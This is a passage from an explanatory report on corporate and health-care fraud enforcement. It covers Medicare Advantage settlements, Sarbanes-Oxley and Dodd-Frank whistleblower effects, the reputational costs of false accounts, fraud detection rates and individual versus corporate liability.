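Independent Health allegedly billed for conditions that were exaggerated or did not exist (ABC News, *In Settling Fraud Case, N.Y. Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay*, 2024). Independence Blue Cross allegedly failed to withdraw inaccurate diagnoses (Gleeson, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*, 2026). A settlement need not establish that the accusations were true. The Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Complete Health to Pay $14,100,000* (2026), for example, states that liability had not been determined in that case.

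The Villages Health reported itself in December 2024. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2025, so the government may not collect the full amount. A subsidiary of Humana, one of the three insurers that had received the false diagnoses, then bought the business.

The settlements are large, but much smaller than the extra payments to insurers. In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that Medicare would pay Advantage insurers $84 billion more that year than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributed about $40 billion of the difference to insurers recording more diagnoses. The four 2026 settlements in the table total $1.1 billion, less than 3% of that $40 billion, even though they cover several years of conduct. Much of the $40 billion may be lawful, since the estimate doesn't separate false diagnoses from real ones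 that traditional Medicare would have missed.

In fiscal 2025 the Justice Department recovered a record $6.8 billion under the Act, more than $5.7 billion of it from health care, according to congressional testimony by Tillipman (2026). That total could rise because of more fraud or better enforcement. Leder-Luis expects the recent settlements to change insurers' behaviour. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing how fast risk scores grew at insurers that had faced suits and at similar insurers that had not.

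Audits could reach more insurers than lawsuits do. Medicare compares the diagnoses of a sample of members with their medical records. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $100. The insurer owes $20,000 if Medicare recovers only the overpayments in the sample, but $5 million if it applies the average to all members. A 2023 rule allowed Medicare to extrapolate in this way for payments from 2018 onwards, and in May 2025 Medicare announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year. That September, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on procedural grounds after Humana sued. More audits will do little to deter insurers if each audit can recover only the overpayments in a small sample.

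### Diagnoses that a doctor can defend

The Act punishes people who knowingly submit false claims, so a diagnosis that a doctor sincerely believes is hard to challenge, much like a LIBOR submission within the range of honest opinion. The diagnoses at The Villages Health were easier to challenge. Some lacked adequate support in patients' records, and others rested on changes that the treating doctor had neither made nor approved, according to *Florida provider group pays $541.5M to settle MA diagnosis inflation allegations*, in the trade outlet Becker's.

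The government's case against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, shows how hard it can be to prove that diagnoses are false. The government accused the company of keeping more than $2 billion in payments for unsupported diagnoses. In March 2025, a special master the court appointed to review the evidence advised the judge to rule for UnitedHealth, because the government had not shown that the diagnoses were unsupported.

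Still, suits can reduce billing that isn't obviously false. Hospitals accused of unnecessary admissions could defend them as medical judgement, yet they admitted fewer patients after the suits. A court may be unable to say whether one patient with chest pain needed to be admitted, but it can consider whether managers pressed doctors to admit patients for the revenue. Civil suits failed to reduce ambulance claims, even though many were plainly unjustified. Suits seem to need both evidence of dishonesty and a defendant with something to lose in order to work. No study has directly compared suits over false diagnoses with suits over defensible ones.

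Large insurers could lose a lot of money in a False Claims Act suit, but many of their extra diagnoses may be accurate. An insurer can send a nurse to a member's home, find a real but mild condition and collect more money without treating it. Lawsuits can't stop this because the diagnosis is true, but Medicare could by paying less for such diagnoses. Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, attribute fraud partly to payment rates that make it profitable and partly to expected penalties that are too low, so a better payment formula would reduce the reward for fraud as well as for lawful gaming.

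### The challenge to private enforcement

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam suits, in which whistleblowers sue on behalf of the United States, were unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had brought the case, accusing medical groups and insurers of inflating risk scores. The judge held that a whistleblower in such a suit acts as a federal officer, and that the Constitution requires the government to appoint its officers.

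On 1 September 2026, a federal appeal court unanimously rejected that argument but sent the case back for the judge to consider two others, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) explains. Those arguments rest on the president's executive power and constitutional duty to ensure that the laws are faithfully carried out. Opponents argue that Congress can't give part of that job to private people whom the president doesn't control.

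Supporters can point out that the government keeps considerable control. In November 2026, Willett upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's suit over vaccine trials. The government had declined to join the suit and later asked for it to be dismissed. Similar constitutional challenges are pending in other appeal courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* (2026), and Janssen has raised one against its $1.6 billion judgment. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that three Supreme Court justices have encouraged such challenges.

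If the challengers win, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases for triple damages. But whistleblowers filed 71% of all suits under the Act between 1987 and 2018. Without a share of the money, fewer employees would have reason to risk their jobs.

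## Did Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme reduce false accounts?

Investors judge a company's managers largely by its profit, a figure the managers themselves produce. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it kept off its books. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made its losses look like profits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. In 2010, after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, Congress added cash rewards for informants in the Dodd-Frank Act. Signs of manipulated accounts became less common after each law, but there is better evidence that Dodd-Frank caused the decline than that Sarbanes-Oxley did.

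### What executives had to sign

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every publicly traded company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as having a second person approve each payment. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and doing so wilfully up to 20 years and $5 million.

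If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the same two executives must give back any bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the false report. This rule, known as a clawback, applies even if somebody else falsified the figures. Managers must assess the company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check them. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting fraud can claim reinstatement and back pay.

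In Becker's terms, the prison sentences and the clawback increase the punishment, S, while the audits and employee protections should raise the chance of being caught, p. The longer sentences probably added little, since Bernard Ebbers, who ran WorldCom, received 25 years in 2005 for fraud committed before the Act. Certification makes it harder for executives to blame their subordinates, but prosecutors still have to prove that the executives knew the accounts were false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the rule, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

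Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company still pays its auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. But a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor, and a new national board inspects auditors' work.

### From accounting entries to business decisions

Reported profit differs from the cash a company takes in because of accruals, the entries that record income and costs in the period they belong to. A company that delivers $1 million of goods in December counts the sale at once, even if customers pay in March. It also has to estimate how much of that money customers will never pay. Lowering the estimate from 5% to 2% adds $30,000 to this year's profit. Like a LIBOR submission, the lower estimate could be a lie or an optimistic opinion.

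Managers can also raise profit by changing what the company does, which researchers call real earnings management. In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for three methods: bringing sales forward with discounts or easy credit; cutting spending on research, advertising and administration; and making more goods than the company needs. To see how the third method works, suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 100,000 units a year. If it makes only those units, each carries $10 of fixed costs. If it makes 125,000, each carries $8, so the cost of the units sold falls by $200,000, raising profit by the same amount. The remaining $200,000 of fixed costs is recorded in the value of the unsold stock.

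All of this can be legal, so an auditor who finds it has nothing to correct. But it can do more damage than a false entry, because the company has actually cut research or filled a warehouse with unsold goods. In a survey of executives cited by Cohen and colleagues, 80% said they would cut spending such as research to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

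Cohen and colleagues studied 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. For each industry and year, they predicted a company's normal accruals from its change in sales and its property and equipment. If they predicted accruals worth 3% of assets and the company reported 8%, they attributed the other 5% to the managers' choices. These unexplained accruals grew until 2001 and fell significantly after Sarbanes-Oxley, while real earnings management increased. Companies that had only just met a profit target had the clearest motive to manipulate earnings, and they showed the same shift.

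Companies seem to have switched from methods an auditor might catch to methods that are harder to detect. The evidence that the Act caused the switch is weaker. Every listed company came under the Act at about the same time, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the scandals' publicity and the prosecutions that followed could explain the fall in accruals. On their combined measure, real earnings management was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before the Act. Unexplained accruals are also not always manipulation. Of 12 companies with very high values that the researchers examined, more than half had made large write-offs or restructuring charges, which can be honest responses to a bad year.

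Later work has made the switch look less certain. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on how researchers designed the test. It also found that companies substituted one method for the other less after the Act than before. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, found that real earnings management fell after the reforms. Accrual manipulation also fell, but returned to its earlier level in the long run.

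If that last result is right, Sarbanes-Oxley may have frightened managers for a few years without permanently changing how they report profit. That would resemble the drunk-driving crackdown that worked until drivers learned how small the risk of being caught was. The studies agree that accrual manipulation fell soon after the Act, but they disagree about what replaced it and how long the fall lasted.

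*The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* found that the increase in real earnings management reduced companies' value and that investors were slow to notice. If a company skips research to raise its reported profit, investors can't recover that research later, whereas they can correct a false profit figure once the truth comes out.

Executive pay may also have encouraged manipulation. In the 2008 version of their study, Cohen and colleagues linked accruals that raised profit to stock options that executives had not yet exercised. Sarbanes-Oxley still allowed companies to pay executives in stock options.

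### Protection without a reward

Employees often know about fraud long before a regulator does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, while the SEC, the financial markets regulator, exposed about 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

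The share of frauds that employees exposed did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened their protection, though the data covered only about two years under the Act. In health care, where the False Claims Act already paid informants, employees exposed 41% of frauds, against 14% elsewhere. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of fraud, since a nurse can spot a false bill more easily than an engineer can spot a false balance sheet. But the gap still suggests that protection alone was not enough to get more employees to expose fraud.

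Dodd-Frank added financial rewards for whistleblowers. An informant who voluntarily gives the SEC original information receives 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business gives the example of Zimmer Biomet, a medical device company that paid a $30 million penalty in 2017 over kickbacks in Brazil. A former surgeon who had tipped off the SEC received $4.5 million, or 15%. Informants don't have to work for the company and, unlike whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, don't have to sue anyone.

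The SEC also needed to act on good tips. The analyst Harry Markopolos warned it about Madoff several times before the fraud collapsed (Lee, 2017, *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?*). A reward would have made no difference while the agency ignored his warnings.

### Finding companies the law had already reached

Dodd-Frank's whistleblower rewards, like Sarbanes-Oxley, applied to all listed companies at once. A fall in fraud after 2011 could therefore have come from the economic recovery or from other parts of Dodd-Frank. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, drew their comparison group from companies that already faced a similar threat from whistleblowers.

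By 2010, 17 states and Washington, D.C., had their own false claims laws that could cover financial fraud. State pension funds own shares, so a company that deceives its shareholders may also be defrauding a state. If California's pension fund holds shares in a Texas software company, an employee who exposes the company's false accounts might be able to claim a reward under California's law. Before Dodd-Frank, therefore, only companies in these states' pension fund portfolios had faced paid informants.

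Berger and Lee compared how the risk of fraud changed in the two groups. If it fell by 5% at companies that already faced a state law and by 22% at the others, the difference of 17 percentage points would be the estimated effect of the new programme. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recovering economy, would cancel out. The estimate could be too low, because Dodd-Frank may also have deterred fraud at the companies that already faced a state law.

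The researchers measured the risk of misstatement with the F-score, which others had built by comparing companies caught misstating their accounts with the rest. It combines signs such as unusual accruals, changes in business performance and whether a company is raising money from investors. The score is a company's estimated probability of misstatement divided by the average probability. If 4 companies in 1,000 misstate their accounts in a typical year and the model gives one company a probability of 8 in 1,000, its F-score is 2.

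Using data on more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, Berger and Lee found that the F-score fell by 12% to 22% more at newly exposed companies, depending on the statistical model. They combined the midpoint, 17%, with an outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. That gives

0.17 × 11.2% = 1.9%

of large companies that avoid fraud because of the programme. The reduction in the expected annual cost of fraud would be about 0.29% of those companies' stock market value. Since almost none of the companies had been the subject of an award, this would be general deterrence.

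The state laws provide a second test, because companies' exposure to them changed as states adopted the laws in different years and pension funds bought and sold shares. Berger and Lee estimate that exposure to a state law reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and by more where the rewards were larger. Lee had estimated a 7% reduction in her 2017 thesis, an earlier stage of this research. She also checked states whose laws covered only fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Those laws did not reward employees for exposing false accounts, and they had no effect on the estimated risk of fraud. This makes it less likely that the results only reflect the kinds of company that state pension funds prefer.

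It is less clear that managers knew about the threat. Few people would guess that a pension fund's purchase of shares could expose their company to another state's whistleblower law. Lee expected a stronger effect where the funds owned more of the company, since managers would be more likely to notice, but she did not find one. She takes this to mean that exposure itself matters, but it could also mean that something else about these companies lowered their scores.

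The other main weakness is the F-score, which correctly classifies about 70% of companies known to have misstated their accounts and so misses nearly a third even of the frauds that regulators found. Managers who adopt a new method of deception may also leave none of the signs seen in earlier frauds. And the score can fall without any change in honesty, such as when a company takes fewer risks or stops issuing shares. Lee's thesis offers partial reassurance, because most of the fall in scores under the state laws came from the parts linked to revenue and accruals, where companies most often misstate their accounts.

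### Other signs of deterrence

*Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2017) reached a similar result with different comparison groups. In its data from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals at American companies were about 11% lower after the programme began. They fell more in the United States than in Canada, and did not fall significantly at health care companies, which had long faced paid informants under the False Claims Act.

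Among 224 companies whose internal reporting systems had been rated, the fall was larger at those with weak systems. This fits the theory well, because employees with nobody to tell inside the company have more reason to go to the SEC, so managers there should worry most about the programme.

Wiedman and Zhu also found that companies reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. That evidence is less convincing because companies produce these reports themselves, and could have either fixed the weaknesses or stopped admitting to them. A fall in abnormal accruals also doesn't rule out that managers switched to cutting research or overproducing. A whistleblower has nothing illegal to report when a manager cancels a research project to meet a profit target.

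Insider trading can be used as a check that doesn't rely on accounting models. Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, compared companies where the programme had raised the likelihood of whistleblowing by different amounts. At the more affected companies, executives and directors made smaller profits when they bought their own company's shares, and insiders sold less often before bad news. Employees who might report false accounts could also report suspicious trades, so the same threat may have discouraged both.

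### Costs and objections

Companies have complained about the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley since it passed, especially the cost of auditing internal controls. Much of the work is the same whatever a company's size, so the burden is heavier for small companies, and Dodd-Frank permanently exempted the smallest from the outside audit of internal controls. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when companies lost their exemption. That is a substantial sum for a small company, and it doesn't include the time its own staff spend on the work.

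The whistleblower programme imposes fewer direct costs. Chicago Booth reports that Berger and Lee found no significant effect on audit fees. But they did not assess other costs, such as investigating false accusations, so their estimate of the benefit can't show whether the programme is worthwhile overall.

Many companies lobbied against the rewards, arguing that employees would go straight to the SEC instead of using the internal reporting systems built under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to research that Wiedman and Zhu describe, the companies that lobbied had significantly weaker systems than those that did not. The objection may still be valid for companies with good systems. To address this concern, the SEC can give a larger award to people who report internally first, although it doesn't require them to.

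Lee points out that rewards could also discourage some people who report fraud out of principle, if others will assume they did it for the money. This is close to the moral explanation of the Haifa day-care fines, in which a payment changed what people thought they were doing. State laws with bigger rewards had a larger effect, which suggests that money helps on balance.

### Whom the courts protect

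The Supreme Court has widened whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley and narrowed it under Dodd-Frank. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), it extended Sarbanes-Oxley's protection to employees of private firms that work for listed companies. Mutual funds, for example, usually have no employees of their own, so the people likely to discover fraud at a fund work for its outside managers.

Dodd-Frank offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to court, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to complain to the Labor Department first, within 180 days. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously limited the Dodd-Frank protection to people who had reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had complained only to senior managers before losing his job. Someone in his position can still use Sarbanes-Oxley. But the ruling gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before telling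 their employer, as the companies that lobbied had feared.

In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court made it easier for whistleblowers to win retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. Trevor Murray, an analyst, said that UBS had dismissed him in 2012 for reporting pressure to slant his research. The court ruled unanimously that he had to prove only that his report had contributed to the dismissal, not that UBS had meant to retaliate. In 2025, an appeal court threw out his verdict of roughly $900,000 for a second time because of a different error in the judge's instructions to the jury. Thirteen years of litigation may discourage employees from reporting more than the easier legal standard encourages them.

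### Smaller awards and more tips

A potential informant also has to guess how much the SEC will pay. The table combines figures from the SEC, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards to individuals | Average award |
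|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few large awards make up much of these totals. Almost a third of the 2026 total went to one person, who helped expose a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). When Wang wrote in August, the year's total was only $88 million, and most people whose awards were public had received less than $500,000.

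Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer whom Wang quotes, calls the small awards "self-defeating" because senior executives won't risk their careers for them. His clients would benefit from larger payments, but his argument is sound if insiders weigh the reward against lost income. The SEC was not short of money for awards, since the fund that pays them held $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year the agency rejected claims from 275 people, in some cases because its staff had never used their information.

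Smaller awards had not reduced the number of tips by 2025. The SEC received about 27,000 that year, up from about 24,980 in 2024, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. Two people submitted about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and more than 14,000 of those in 2024. Excluding theirs, the number rose by more than a third, from just under 11,000 to about 15,000, compared with 8% overall. Informants described only 11% of all the 2025 tips as concerning companies' disclosures and accounts. Like any count of reported misconduct, these figures can't show whether the programme still deters fraud.

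A whistleblower is paid only if the SEC wins a large enough case, and the SEC is bringing fewer cases. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), and Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports a 22% fall from the previous year. The agency's leaders say case counts are a poor measure of success, and a regulator that deterred more fraud would find less of it to punish. But managers who see fewer cases may conclude that they are less likely to be punished. The data in both studies of accounting manipulation end in 2014, so they can't show whether deterrence has lasted despite smaller awards and fewer cases.

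## Does a firm caught misreporting lose more to the law or to the market?

A company whose false accounts come to light probably loses less to fines and lawsuits than to the damage to its reputation, even though Sarbanes-Oxley raised the legal penalties. The best-known study estimates that the reputational damage costs about 7.5 times as much as the fines and lawsuits, though later research suggests this may be too high. Companies that harm outsiders, rather than their own customers or investors, seem to lose little beyond the legal penalty.

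### Splitting the fall in share price

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined the 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounting between 1978 and 2002. Fines and shareholder settlements averaged $23.5 million per company. Regulators fined just 47 of the companies, and half of those fines were $890,000 or less.

Investors reacted much more strongly. Shares fell 25% on average on the day the first sign of trouble became public, and fell again as investigations, charges and lawsuits followed. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted movements in the wider market and added up the falls on all those days. For the 384 companies with enough data, the total averaged 38%.

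Part of that fall corrects an inflated share price rather than penalizing the company. Suppose a company has $100 million of assets on its books, and investors value companies in its industry at 1.5 times their assets, so its shares are worth $150 million. If managers invent another $10 million of assets, the shares rise to $165 million. When the truth comes out, the first $15 million of the fall only reverses that rise.

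To estimate this correction, the researchers took the largest write-off each company made after the misconduct and multiplied it by the usual ratio for its industry. They also subtracted the fines and settlements, assuming that investors had predicted these correctly on average. They called the remainder lost reputation:

lost reputation = total fall − correction − legal penalties.

| Part of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of the loss | Per dollar of false value |
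|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the false value | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Fines and settlements | $13.6 billion | 8.8% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |
| Total | $152.5 billion | 100% | $4.08 |

The last column comes from dividing one dollar by the correction's share of the loss: 1 ÷ 0.2453 = $4.08. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

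"Lost reputation" is used broadly here to cover lenders who charge more, suppliers who demand better terms and customers who doubt that the company will honour its warranties. It also includes the cost of new controls and the time managers spend dealing with investigators.

### How much of the remainder is reputation?

Lost reputation is the part of the loss that the other estimates don't explain, so it also includes their errors. For example, investors may have paid well above the industry ratio for a company that seemed to be growing fast. If the true accounts show that it wasn't growing, its shares will fall further than the formula predicts, even if everyone still trusts the managers. When Karpoff and colleagues raised the ratio by 50% to test this, lost reputation was still more than five times the legal penalties. But their estimate also depended on how they measured the correction.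 In a group of 47 companies, lost reputation made up 47% of the loss when they used write-offs and 72% when they used restated profits.

Adding up share-price changes over many announcements creates another problem, because other news may move the shares on the same days and some information leaks out beforehand. Britain offered a cleaner test because, for most of the 2000s, its financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when it was over, together with the fine, and shareholders almost never sued afterwards. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, excluded cases with leaks or other news that could distort the result, which left 40. Shares fell by an average of 1.7% over three days, and the estimated reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

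That ratio is close to the American one, but the losses were far smaller. The British payments were typically about 0.01% of a company's market value, so even a modest fall in that value is large by comparison. Many of the cases also concerned unsuitable products or late announcements, which alarm investors less than invented profits do.

Both studies may belong to a literature that overstates market losses. In *Financial crime and punishment* (2024), de Batz and Kočenda pooled 480 estimates from 111 studies of how share prices react to news of financial crime. They concluded that published results overstate the average fall by more than three times, because studies that find large falls are more likely to be published. They still found that markets punished accounting fraud especially severely.

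The average bias across 111 studies may not apply to this one, which set out to cover every federal case of its kind. But as a rough calculation, if the true loss were a third of $4.08, or $1.36, the dollar of false value and the 36 cents of legal penalties would account for all of it, leaving nothing for reputation. The British results make it likely that some reputational loss is real, but its size is much less certain than a figure of $2.71 suggests.

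The market's penalty also depends on the law, because investors can't punish a fraud they don't know about. More than half of the first signs of trouble that Karpoff and colleagues identified were companies' own admissions. Companies might admit far less if they had no auditors and no legal duty to publish accurate accounts.

### Who was harmed

The British cases suggest that investors care a great deal about who the victim is. In 26 of the 40, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, and its shares fell by an average of 2.6%. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for instance through poor checks on money laundering, and its shares rose by 0.2% on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

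Studies of pollution point the same way. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary by the investment company Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by about 1.7% when the press first reported an allegation. Mirova reports that lost reputation made up roughly a fifth of the loss, an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this with the original data and also found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases.

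The likely explanation is self-interest. A lender who discovers that a company falsified its accounts has to worry about being repaid, and a customer who was sold an unsuitable pension may expect the next product to be no better. But a factory's paint is the same whether or not the factory pollutes a river somewhere else, so a customer who disapproves of the pollution still has no practical reason to stop buying the paint.

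Armour and colleagues therefore argued on VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. They saw the huge LIBOR fines as a sign that regulators had begun to do so. The same reasoning may apply to insurers that inflate Medicare risk scores. The government pays for the false diagnoses, while members may notice no difference in their care and so have little reason to switch insurers.

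Public bodies are even harder to punish this way, because they have no share price and even the people they harm often can't leave. A burglary victim in Washington can't report the crime to a rival police force. Parents in Atlanta could look for a charter school or move house, but most children stayed where they were. Veterans had little choice until Congress paid for private care.

No study here measured what public bodies lose, so we can only infer it from what companies lose. In the American estimates, a company lost $3.08 for each dollar of false value, beyond that dollar, and legal penalties made up $0.36 of this, or about 12%. If a public body faced similar legal penalties and nothing else, it would escape most of the punishment that a company faces. Larger fines would not make up the difference well, because taxpayers would pay them. Independent measurement is therefore more important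 for schools, hospitals and police forces than for companies whose customers and lenders can go elsewhere.

### The frauds nobody found

Whether a loss of $3.08 is enough to deter a company depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Karpoff and colleagues made a rough guess of at least 40%, by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their accounts. But a company with undiscovered fraud has no reason to correct its accounts, so the true rate could be much lower.

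The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave researchers a better way to estimate it. Andersen had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed companies in the United States. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search the books for hidden problems. Investors betting on falling share prices were searching too, as were journalists.

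Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The companies had therefore started it before anyone could have foreseen the extra scrutiny. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, and the scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients, then

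normal chance of detection = rate found at other companies ÷ rate found at former Andersen clients.

For example, if investigators found fraud at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the others, the normal chance of detection would be one in three. Dyck and colleagues estimated a similar detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%) for the kinds of misreporting that auditors are best placed to find.

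The study found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies between 1998 and 2000. The two groups again looked much the same in 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If the new auditors missed some of the fraud, the normal detection rate would be lower than 33%. But nervous auditors may have demanded corrections to borderline accounting they would normally have accepted, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was.

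In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. If only a third of frauds came to light, about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%. The 3.4% figure is based on allegations that companies settled and that were not proved in court.

Some of these cases involved secrets, such as price-fixing, that a new auditor would be unlikely to discover. Using securities fraud cases alone, Dyck and colleagues calculated a detection rate of 47%, which would put the total at about 7%. They consider 47% too high because the extra scrutiny probably missed many such cases. They also estimated that 41% of large companies misreported their accounts in some way more serious than a clerical error, though many of these misstatements may have been too small to matter to investors.

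Hidden fraud can also be expensive. The Japanese company Olympus concealed a $730 million loss for about 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions that cost $300 million. Dyck and colleagues assumed that fraud destroys 25% of a company's market value if it is detected and 11% if it isn't. Across all listed American companies, this comes to 1.6% of market value a year, or $830 billion in 2021. On the same assumptions, Sarbanes-Oxley would have covered its compliance costs of about $20 billion in 2004 if it had reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%. But the 25% comes from Karpoff and colleagues' estimate of lost reputation, so if that estimate is too high, these totals are too.

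### A bad bet for shareholders

The two studies together give a rough expected penalty for false accounts. A company that inflates its value by a dollar has a one-in-three chance of losing that dollar plus another $3.08, an expected loss of about $1.36. In Becker's terms, that should deter the company, because the most it could gain is a dollar.

The margin is thin, however. If the chance of detection is 24%, the bottom of the estimated range, the expected loss falls to 98 cents and the company roughly breaks even. If share prices fall by only a third as much as the study found, the expected loss is about 45 cents and the company profits from false accounts. The calculation also treats every detected fraud as a federal case, but many lead only to a private lawsuit or a correction, which probably costs the company less.

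Even a large expected loss may not deter misreporting, because executives decide what to report and shareholders bear most of the loss. Suppose a chief executive owns 0.5% of a company and inflates its value by $100 million. The expected loss is $136 million, but the executive's share is only $680,000. If the higher profit brings a $2 million bonus, the executive still gains, before counting the risk of dismissal or prison.

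Shareholders who sell while the fraud is hidden keep their gain from the inflated price. An executive who sells in time can profit from both the bonus and the shares, unless someone later claws the money back. Investors who buy the shares in good faith lose the most when the price falls, although they could not have seen the fraud in the accounts.

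## Is it more effective to punish the person or the organisation?

A chief executive can profit from false accounts because shareholders bear most of the expected loss. Prosecuting executives would correct that, but is difficult in a large company. Federal white-collar convictions in the United States halved between 2011 and 2024, although the Justice Department repeatedly promised to prioritise prosecuting individuals. Managers caught misreporting usually lose their jobs but go to prison much less often. When many junior staff game a figure, punishing the organisation makes more sense, provided it has money to lose and can change the targets.

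### Who knew the figure was false?

In a 2018 speech, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Delivers Remarks*, Rosenstein argued that cases against companies often hurt innocent employees and shareholders without effectively punishing the people who made the corrupt decisions. A large company may also treat the fine as a business expense.

It is often hard to prove who made the decision, though. Suppose the head of a division demands 10% more sales, a regional manager warns that anyone who falls short will lose their job, and a clerk invents 50 orders. The clerk knows the orders are false. The regional manager may suspect it, while the head of the division sees only that the region met its target. A prosecutor who charges any of them with fraud has to prove what that person knew, so the clerk is the easiest to convict, but convicting the clerk leaves the next one with the same target.

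Several of the earlier cases were similar. Atlanta's superintendent never stood trial but some of her teachers did, only one Wells Fargo executive faced criminal charges, and the longest sentence over LIBOR went to a trader, Tom Hayes.

A company is easier to hold responsible than an employee. American law generally makes a company liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if no director knew. The company can also abolish the performance target, which a clerk can't do.

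### Credit for naming names

Sally Yates, then the Justice Department's second-ranking official, conceded in a memo to federal prosecutors that responsibility in large companies can be spread across many people and that senior executives may be far removed from the misconduct (*Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, 2015). Investigators may have to piece together what happened from millions of documents, and Yates wanted companies to do more of that work.

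Companies that help an investigation can earn cooperation credit, such as a smaller fine. Under the Yates memo, a company earned none unless it identified everyone involved, whatever their rank, and gave prosecutors all the relevant facts about them. A settlement with the company could no longer shield individuals from prosecution, except in extraordinary circumstances. Before settling with a company, prosecutors also needed a clear plan for dealing with the individuals involved.

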